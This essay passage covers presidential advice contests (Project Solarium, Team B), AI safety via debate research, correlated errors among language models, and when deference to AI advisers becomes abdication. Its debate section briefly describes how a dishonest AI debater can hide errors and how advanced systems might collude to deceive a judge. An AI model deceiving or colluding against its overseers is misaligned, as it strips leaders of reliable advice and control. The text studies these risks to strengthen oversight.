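- Task Force A, under the diplomat George Kennan, took containment. The United States would keep strong forces, build up its allies and exploit Soviet weaknesses without materially raising the risk of general war. The team had instructions to assume that time could work in the West's favour.
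- Task Force B, under Major General James McCormack, took deterrence by a fixed line. Washington would announce that any military advance beyond the borders of the Soviet bloc meant general war.
- Task Force C, under Admiral Richard Conolly, took what people later called rollback. The United States would try to break up the Soviet bloc by political, economic, covert and military pressure, and would accept a greater risk of general war.

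Kennan had devised containment, so he was defending his own idea. For the other teams, the planners tried to match people to the work. Under the plan attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, Task Force B would include experts on nuclear weapons, Task Force C would include people with experience of "subversive planning", and every team would have at least one specialist on Russia. The teams would hear the same briefings from the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and the State Department, share advisers on logistics and costs, and meet often to exchange ideas. A separate panel would criticise their drafts in June. Officials who came to answer questions would hear only that they were helping with a War College project.

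The teams worked for about six weeks at the National War College and presented their cases on July 16. According to a timetable in the State Department's records, each team had two hours and all questions came at the end, so the president heard every team before any had to defend its case. The audience included the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense, the Joint Chiefs and the director of the CIA.

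Eisenhower then summed up, according to notes in the State Department's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council*. He thought the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, because individual freedom would not survive it. He also thought the similarities between the three cases mattered more than the differences, and asked the teams to combine the best parts into one policy.

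The teams refused, and after the president had left the room they told Robert Cutler, his national security assistant, that they could produce a watered-down compromise but could not really agree. Teams A and C were furthest apart. Kennan's Team A expected the Soviet system to change if the West waited, while Conolly's Team C thought time was on Moscow's side and the Soviet Union had to be "shaken apart". Cutler wrote that the president "seemed very put out". He had the council's staff summarise the three cases, and its planners worked from the summaries.

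On October 30 Eisenhower approved the resulting policy, NSC 162/2, in which the National Security Council (1953) called for the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" on the Soviet Union. The Council rejected much of Task Force C's programme, judging that the United States could not detach any major satellite country from Moscow except with Soviet consent or by war, and that the Communist government in China was firmly in control. It adopted Task Force B's idea of telling Moscow which actions would almost certainly lead to general war, but added that such threats would lose force as nuclear war became more destructive for both sides. Like Task Force A, it emphasised allies and hoped that Soviet leaders might change over time. Hudson reports that the first journalist to describe Solarium, in 1956, also saw the outcome as a mixture of A and B.

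The exercise is weak evidence that an ordinary leader could do the same. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe and later NATO's forces, and few presidents have been better able to judge a strategic argument. All three teams thought the American economy could carry the cost of their strategies, but Eisenhower worried that asking a free people for too much over a long period would require more and more government control. His administration chose to rely on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than large armies. Whether he was right is debatable, but none of the teams had argued his side, and a less confident president might have taken their agreement as settling the question.

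Nobody can say how much better the policy was than the one Eisenhower would have chosen without Solarium. Hudson points out that most of the documents stayed secret for more than 30 years, and that Solarium's reputation grew only after historians had begun to think better of Eisenhower in general. His own administration never made the method part of its routine.

### Team B

In the mid-1970s, critics of American intelligence arranged a different kind of contest. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments, underrated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. Its chairman was George Anderson, who had wanted to attack Cuba in 1962 when he was head of the navy. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he wrote to President Ford in August 1975 to propose a competing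 analysis. CIA director William Colby opposed the idea, according to POGO's *It's Time to Bench Team B*, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it in 1976.

Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* describes the three panels of outsiders. One examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another examined Soviet defences against American bombers. The third, which became the famous one, considered what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, among the others who attended on August 18. Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, whom the planners of Solarium had once wanted for Kennan's team, and he joined. The panel stated openly in its report that the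 organisers had picked people known to take a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus.

In that report, finished in December 1976, the panel argued that Soviet leaders wanted superiority rather than parity and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of relying on technical data about weapons and neglecting what the Soviets wanted them for. The panel suggested that Moscow might have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number that year was about 235. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and treated the lack of evidence as a sign that one might already be in service. Such reasoning is hard for any judge to test, because finding evidence and finding none both count as support for the same conclusion.

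Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, a hostile account, adds that Soviet military production had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s. It cites the historian Anne Cahn, who found that some CIA estimates that Team B attacked as too low were actually too high. If so, the contest pushed the official view further from the truth. According to Powerbase's *Team B*, the historian Raymond Garthoff found the result unsurprising given the members' assumptions.

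Team B's defenders have a serious reply. SourceWatch's *Team B Strategic Initiatives Panel* quotes one who says that both sides analysed the same material, that the CIA had approved every member of Team B, and that most of them were hardly outsiders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still endorses the complaint that analysts looked at each Soviet weapon in isolation and let rivalry between agencies distort their work. The critics had also been right before, since American estimates in the 1960s repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles. Warsaw Pact war plans made public after the Cold War assumed heavy use of nuclear weapons, which supports part of what Pipes's panel said about doctrine. The Senate committee did not try to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union.

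A panel can criticize a method well and still produce a bad estimate, however. A leader could have accepted the panel's advice to study Soviet aims more closely without accepting its conclusions about them. Paul Warnke, an arms control official quoted by Militarist Monitor, thought it should have been obvious that an "independent" analysis of Soviet aims could not produce useful results. Estimates of weapons are easier to check than estimates of aims, because counting the bombers can reveal an error like the one about the Backfire.

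### What separated the two exercises

| | Project Solarium | Team B's panel on Soviet aims |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Officials assigned a different strategy to each team | Members argued for what they already believed |
| Balance | Three teams of similar rank, each with Russia specialists | Senior hard-liners faced the CIA's own analysts |
| Evidence | Common briefings and shared technical advisers | The same intelligence files for both sides |
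| Judge | The president, who would make the decision | No single judge, and a sponsor that already favoured one side |

The teams in both exercises shared the same evidence, so that can't explain why one exercise has a much better reputation than the other. How evenly the teams were matched probably mattered more. Pipes later recalled that in November 1976 the CIA sent young analysts to a meeting where they had to face professors, generals and former senior officials, so an observer would have learned more about the speakers' experience than about Soviet bombers.

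The choice of members also made the panel's disagreement with the official estimate uninformative. A panel of known pessimists was going to find the estimate too optimistic whether or not it was, so that conclusion alone should have changed nobody's mind. The Solarium teams also disagreed by design, but everyone in the room knew that, and Eisenhower had to weigh their arguments. To learn something from the disagreement itself, the advisory board would have needed several panels whose members had different outlooks, to see whether the optimists also moved towards a darker view.

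Ford lost the election in November 1976, before Team B finished its report, so the president the exercise was meant for never used it to make a decision. Parts of the report soon leaked, and Team B's members continued the argument in public. Solarium stayed secret, so its participants had less reason to try to impress outsiders. Eisenhower had chosen the options and worried about the budget from the start, so he was not a neutral judge. But he would bear the consequences of choosing badly, and he had no stake in which of the three teams had the better argument.

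### Multiple advocacy and the devil's advocate

The political scientist Alexander George turned this kind of arrangement into a general method in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He argued that disagreement between departments is useful only if somebody manages it. The president's office has to make sure each serious option has an advocate, make up for differences in staff and information between advocates, and step in when the process goes wrong, for example when the advocates quietly agree among themselves before the president hears them.

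Somebody neutral has to manage the debate, which proved difficult in practice. Alexander Moens studied the Carter administration's decisions on arms control, the Ogaden war, China and the fall of the Shah of Iran. He concluded that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had stopped brokering other people's views and started advocating his own. An AI system could organise the debate without favouring a particular policy, but only if it was aligned, and a leader can't assume alignment in a system whose advice she is trying to check.

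A method that takes less work is to appoint a *devil's advocate*, who attacks the favoured plan without having to offer another. In *dialectical inquiry*, a second group builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups using either technique did better than groups that received expert advice without organised opposition. That comparison is close to a leader's choice between one AI adviser and two, although most of the participants were students working on business problems.

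Conflict also has drawbacks. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of real teams and found that those with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. Struggling teams may argue more, so the correlation doesn't prove that arguing does harm. Still, a leader shouldn't expect constant quarrelling among her staff to help her more than a short, organised challenge to a particular plan.

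Everybody also knows that a devil's advocate is playing a part. In 1964 and 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against a larger war in Vietnam. He meant it, but his colleagues came to treat dissent as his role, which let them feel they had considered the other side before they carried on. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in a 2001 experiment that someone who sincerely held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than someone assigned to defend it. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review of the research, concludes that devil's advocacy helps only somewhat against conformity and is seriously difficult to carry out.

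### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed an AI version in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns criticising each other. A human judge, who does not need to understand the whole problem, decides which made the better case. Suppose one adviser says a landing will succeed. The other replies that enemy guns can close the port on the second day, and the first answers that the port is out of range. The leader then only has to settle the guns' range, which her staff can look up.

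The proposal rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Irving and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for it. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class and includes finding the best move in generalised versions of some board games. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and later researchers found that a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent knows it must contain an error but can't say where. A dishonest adviser would have many places to hide such an error in a war plan with hundreds of assumptions.

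The first experiments with modern language models were encouraging. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had judges choose between two answers to questions about a story they had not read, while debaters could quote from it. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of a weaker language model from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tried a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had read something the judge had not, but on other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed compared with the judge answering alone.

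A leader's advisers will have read far more intelligence than she has, and a debate between them can bring out the important passage. They will also reason about the intelligence better than she can, and the evidence that debate helps with that gap is weaker. In the story task, judges could also trust the wording of the quotations they were given. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) warns that many other tasks in this research, such as school mathematics problems, are probably unlike the hard problems on which people will need to supervise AI.

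Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge can only ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges have been less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant was told to defend the wrong answer half the time. In experiments with human consultants, the consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. These results are a fair warning about misaligned advisers, but an adviser that is wrong half the time differs greatly from one that is right 95% of the time. A leader who held a debate on every question and reached the 88% accuracy of Khan's human judges would be right less often than if she simply followed the 95% adviser.

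Newer studies have found mixed results on whether debate makes judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries that needed specialist knowledge to judge. People became more accurate after a debate, especially those who had been less confident. With AI judges, the result depended on the model. In one version, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual standard for ruling out chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found more favourable results for AI judges that graded a stronger model's answers after hearing a critic. So if a president were too busy to hear the arguments and had a simpler AI judge them for her, the government would first have to test that particular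 AI.

Debate also works less well as the debaters become more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four games in which a weaker system tries to supervise a stronger one. Debate gave the supervisor the best chance of success at a given gap in skill, but in all four games that chance fell as the stronger system improved. The study also assumes that the debaters are real opponents, and it warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. For example, two misaligned advisers that both wanted a war could stage a debate about how to start it, and the judge would never hear the case against it.

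### Rivals that make the same mistakes

Two honest advisers can also mislead a leader if they make the same mistakes. Rival Go programs had the same blind spot as KataGo, and researchers have found that language models share mistakes too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 349 models, chance would have produced agreement about 13% of the time, and every pair of models agreed more often than that. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a leader who consults two superhuman advisers may get the same mistakes from both. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend among more accurate models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They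 also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, so an AI judging a debate between advisers would probably favor one similar to itself.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. With nine wrong answers to choose from, random guessing would have put about 23% of the models on the most popular one. The actual share varied widely between questions, and sometimes all 37 gave the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the 91% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions. A leader consulting such a group would do worse by following the majority than by relying on the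 best model, though she would gain a great deal if she could recognise the right answer when she heard it.

Exam questions with a tempting wrong option may exaggerate how often models make the same errors. Forecasting is closer to strategy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower it. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people classifying blurred images.

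The table shows how a correlation of 0.77 would affect the two advisers from the start of this section. It simplifies by applying the figure to right and wrong answers, whereas the study measured errors in probabilities.

| In every 100 decisions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25 | 93.9 |
| Advisers disagree | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Both wrong | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| Leader right, if she picks the right side in 70% of disagreements | 96.9 | 95.4 |

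The second adviser would object to nearly all of the first one's mistakes if their errors were independent, but to only about one in five if their errors were correlated, which would remove most of the benefit of asking it. When the two advisers agreed, they would be right 99.7% of the time with independent errors but only 96% of the time with correlated ones. The leader needed to be about 97% sure to order the risky strike discussed earlier, so the advisers' agreement would be enough only if their errors were independent.

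### Arranging the contest

The leader should get each adviser's recommendation before it has seen the other's. If the two differ, the disagreement is a real warning, and a debate can then help her choose. If she chose correctly in 88% of those debates, as Khan's human judges did, two independent advisers would raise her accuracy to 98.6%. She should expect lower accuracy than that, because disagreements between very good advisers will tend to be hard cases. But she no longer risks spoiling the many decisions on which they agree.

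Governments can also test advisers on the same past problems with known answers and choose two that rarely fail on the same ones. Buying from different developers is a sensible start but not enough, since models from different companies still share many errors. The test should include problems designed to trick the advisers, because a shared weakness like KataGo's may not show up in ordinary use.

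A human staff can provide a third opinion. As the experiment with blurred images suggested, people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so officers may notice things that both machines miss. If the officers are right much less often than the machines, their dissent is a poor reason to adopt their plan, but it can still be a good reason to delay an irreversible strike. Even a fall in confidence from 95% to 83% matters a lot when the possible harm is great.

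When all the advisers agree on such an action, the leader can order one of them to argue against it. A machine will not fear for its career or tire of the role, as Ball's successors might, and it can probably argue an assigned view more convincingly than most people can. Its instructions should require it to cite facts that the staff can check, such as the range of the guns at the port. The staff need to check those facts against sources that neither adviser controls. Without such sources, the leader would be judging which system writes better, and AI systems have already out-argued champion debaters when they could write more.

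The person who sets up the contest should not favor a particular result, and should choose the advisers, the questions and the length of each side's case before anyone knows what the advisers will recommend. Each adviser needs access to the same intelligence and the same computing power. The leader should also see each competing case in full. Eisenhower wanted his teams to merge their cases, and he learned from their refusal that they disagreed about whether time was on America's side. A compromise would have hidden that disagreement.

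Solarium took six weeks. AI systems could exchange their arguments in minutes, but a president would still have to read them, and staff would have to check the facts. In a missile crisis there may be no time for either. Governments could hold these debates in peacetime about existing plans and list the facts each side's case depends on. During a crisis, a leader could then ask which of those facts had changed.

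## When deference is rational and when it is abdication

Even after rival advisers have argued and the staff have checked the facts, a leader may face a recommendation she can't judge for herself. Several philosophers think that taking an expert's word is often the only reasonable thing to do in that position. In politics the same behaviour can amount to *abdication*, which here means that a leader keeps her formal authority but, by deferring, gives up the choice of ends or the ability to question and refuse.

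### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that someone can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think that somebody else does. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had collected the data, and many of the authors did not know how the team had arrived at a given number. If people could rationally believe only what they had checked themselves, even the physicists could not rationally believe their own result.

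Hardwig also thought that a layperson may raise objections but should let the expert settle them, because only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are sound. By this argument, a leader can rationally approve a war plan she doesn't understand, and should usually accept the adviser's answer to her doubts. Hardwig had in mind objections that only an expert can assess, but a spectator could have checked the objection to KataGo's play as it lost its ring of stones.

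Hardwig allowed laypeople to refuse to defer when an expert is biased, lying or covering up for colleagues. He thought such faults matter less among experts because peers will find them out. A layperson who trusts a physicist therefore relies on other physicists to expose a fraud. A superhuman adviser would have no human peers, and rival AI systems may share its mistakes, so a leader would have much less of this protection. Hardwig also limited his argument to claims for which there is evidence, so it covers whether a convoy will get through but not whether the war is worth fighting.

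A layperson also has to work out who the experts are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had made trust in experts sound too blind. He listed five kinds of evidence for choosing between two experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their ratings and credentials, their biases, and their past records.

Most of this evidence would be less useful to a leader judging an AI adviser than to one judging a general. A novice who can't check technical claims may still notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considered this a reasonable sign of expertise, and quick, smooth replies a much weaker one. AI systems can reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right. Goldman also doubted that the number of people who hold a view is much evidence for it when they have all copied one guru. Agreement among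 AI models that learned from much the same text may be little better. Credentials normally come from people who have mastered the subject, and no human would have mastered it as well as a superhuman adviser. A leader might also be unable to see the adviser's biases, since it has no salary or shareholdings to disclose.

The past record is the most useful of the five because a novice can sometimes check results without understanding the method. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. People can check military advice this way only when they soon find out whether it worked.

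### How far deference should go

Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than add to them. This applies when the person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out herself. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's similar view that a layperson's own reasoning on the question "is to be bracketed". The arithmetic of overrides partly supports both views, at least for a leader who can't tell an excellent adviser's errors from its good advice.

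But a leader who sets her own view aside may also lose useful information. Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time and the leader 70%, their errors are independent, and the two options were equally likely to be right at the outset. The advice is then about 98% likely to be right when she agrees with it and 89% when she doesn't. If a mistake either way would be equally bad, she should follow the advice in both cases, so she loses nothing by setting her own view aside. But the risky strike discussed earlier required about 97% confidence, so she should order it on the adviser's recommendation only if she has independently reached the same conclusion. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that people who set aside all their own reasons have no basis for recognising an outrageous claim.

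Zagzebski adapted her view from Joseph Raz's theory of political and legal authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On Raz's test, a person normally has good reason to accept an authority if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself. An adviser could pass this test on logistics but fail it on alliances. A leader has reason to keep her promises to allies and to take only the risks her voters accept. An adviser that ignored these reasons would fail the test on any decision they affected, however well it planned battles.

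Raz recognised that making one's own decision is sometimes more important than making the best one. He also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. A total of thirty numbers could be wrong by thousands, and nobody would notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers includes a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see the mistake. A leader can refuse advice that contains a clear mistake and still defer on everything she can't check.

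### The case against full deference

Even a perfectly accurate adviser would have no right to rule. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". Theories of deference can encourage this fallacy, and *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* warns that readers may take the way these theories describe experts and laypeople to justify a natural hierarchy of intelligence. Citizens elect a leader partly to decide what the country should fight for and how many lives it should risk, and they can remove her if they dislike her choices. If her only explanation for a war is that the machine recommended it, she gives them no reasoning of her own to judge, and they can't vote the machine out.

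Yet a leader who knowingly chooses a worse means to the same end also causes citizens' deaths. Suppose voters want the army to relieve a besieged town with as few deaths as possible. On average, 40 people would die under the adviser's plan and 60 under the leader's own. If she chooses hers to show that she is in charge, about 20 more people will die, and voters will gain no control over the war. Feaver's "right to be wrong" obliges officers to carry out her plan, but it gives her no reason to prefer it.

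In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew misjudged correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The navy's inquiry found, more narrowly, that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

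But it is not always clear which plan is worse. If the leader's plan for the town would lose 60 soldiers instead of 40 but get food to the starving townspeople two days sooner, the choice depends on how she weighs the soldiers against the townspeople. An adviser that simply recommends the plan that loses fewer soldiers has made that judgment for her.

### A right that leaders stop using

A leader could also lose the ability to refuse advice even if no one takes it away. In *The New Unequal Dialogue*, Antulio Echevarria (2020) forecast that political leaders would keep the legal right to overrule military advice but become unwilling to risk using it. He was writing about officers who use narrow AI tools to analyse data, and he called his article speculative.

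Echevarria reasoned that military advice has been easy to dismiss because it is largely opinion, though often experienced opinion. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, rejected the figure as "wildly off the mark". Rejecting it would have been politically riskier if it had come from a system with a long record of good predictions. The American public already tends to trust soldiers more than politicians, so Echevarria expected leaders to see little to gain from contradicting such advice. He thought officers would feel the same pressure, since a commander who lost a battle after departing from the official analysis might be censured.

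The bail judges behaved much as he predicted when they became more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before an election. But some politicians win votes by defying experts, and they might overrule a famous AI adviser more often than they should. Leaders could also buy rival analyses. Echevarria expected this to start an arms race and doubted that it would reliably help politicians, because the supplier would become a third party in their dialogue with the generals.

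He ended by asking whether military judgment should sometimes have a veto over policy, and left the question open. If officers relied on an AI adviser, giving them a veto would in effect give the adviser one, and neither would answer to voters. A weaker power would be safer. When waiting would do no harm, officers could require the leader to take a day and write down her reasons before overruling them. She would still make the decision, and the legislature could later read her reasons.

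### How people defer in practice

*Automation bias* is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in the system meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of leaving it on its automatic settings.

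Horowitz and Kahn gave a similar task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, using pictures that hid some of the features they needed. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its suggestion was correct.

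People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The middle group's higher rate fits the idea that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, so these figures alone can't show that the group's trust was excessive. People who had made no mistakes in practice changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

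Kahn and two colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Military training may explain the difference, though the cadets took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

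Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials counted. This probably overstates the groups' distrust. The number of trials counted roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which includes rounds where participants already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. The study therefore gives a fair idea of how often people follow bad advice but not of how often they reject good advice, and a leader's overrides help only if both rates are low enough.

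Leaders would often find the advice harder to check than the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A superhuman adviser could therefore make leaders less watchful by being right so often.

### Five tests

When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the flight manual's instruction to "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. The pilot defers to the computer but remains responsible for the aircraft. Few people would call this abdication,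 and five questions help to explain why.

*Who set the goal?* The navy set the goal of getting the aircraft safely into the air, and the computer only works out how to do it. A leader should be able to state what a recommendation is meant to achieve and which losses it allows, because a plan that looks technical may contain value judgments she never made.

Whether deference is rational depends partly on whether the adviser's record covers the kind of case at hand. The computer has handled many launches much like the next one. KataGo, a Go program, also had an excellent record, but not against opponents who were looking for its blind spot.

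Unless someone finds out whether the advice was right, a long record shows only that people followed it. Some errors are easy to detect, such as a bad launch, which is obvious within seconds.

An irreversible act, such as a launch, does not always rule out deference to an AI adviser, but it does require the adviser to have a stronger track record.

A leader can still refuse an AI adviser's recommendation only if she has time, an alternative her staff can carry out, and enough political freedom to choose it. The number of times she refuses is a poor guide to whether she can. Suppose an adviser is right 99% of the time, and a leader rejects half of its errors and none of its good advice. She still has a 22% chance of accepting 300 recommendations in a row. A better check is to plant bad recommendations in exercises and see whether she rejects them.

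A leader who has not set the goal, or can no longer refuse, has abdicated even if the advice is excellent. The questions about the record, feedback and reversibility help determine whether following the advice is wise. The table applies all five questions to a supply convoy and to a nuclear first strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

| Test | Convoy route | Nuclear first strike |
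|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The leader and her commanders, who gave a delivery date and a limit on losses | Possibly the adviser, if it decides how to weigh millions of lives on each side |
| Does the record cover this? | Yes, if it includes many convoys against this enemy | No, because no country has launched such an attack on a nuclear power |
| Is there feedback? | Usually within days | Too late to help, and incomplete |
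| Can anyone undo it? | Trucks can often turn back, though deaths are final | No |
| Could the leader refuse? | Yes, by ordering another route | Only if she has time and her own forces could survive an attack |

A civilian leader should normally let the AI adviser choose a convoy's route, and probably shouldn't spend her own time on it. Her staff should monitor convoy losses, because an enemy may learn to predict the adviser's choices. If the best route crosses a neutral country, she should decide whether to use it, because the original goal did not account for the risk of widening the war.

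The first strike does badly on nearly every test. Simulations are a poor substitute for a track record, because someone has to guess how the enemy will behave. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* notes that the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme over a similar problem. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work, and that the enemy could change its weapons' characteristics when it attacked. Feedback is also worse than it first appears, because if the leader strikes on the adviser's prediction of an attack, nobody may ever learn whether the enemy would have attacked.

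Refusing could still be a terrible mistake if the adviser is right. The leader can reasonably trust it on parts of the question where it has a good record, such as whether a radar track matches a known missile. But a first strike should need independent confirmation, and the leader has to judge for herself whether it is worth the deaths.

Abdication can also build up through small decisions. After the adviser has chosen supply routes well for a year, the staff might let it decide which towns to supply first, and then which to stop supplying. A town could fall without any elected official having chosen to give it up. To prevent this, the leader could ask her staff every few months to list the decisions the adviser now makes in practice and who set the goal for each.
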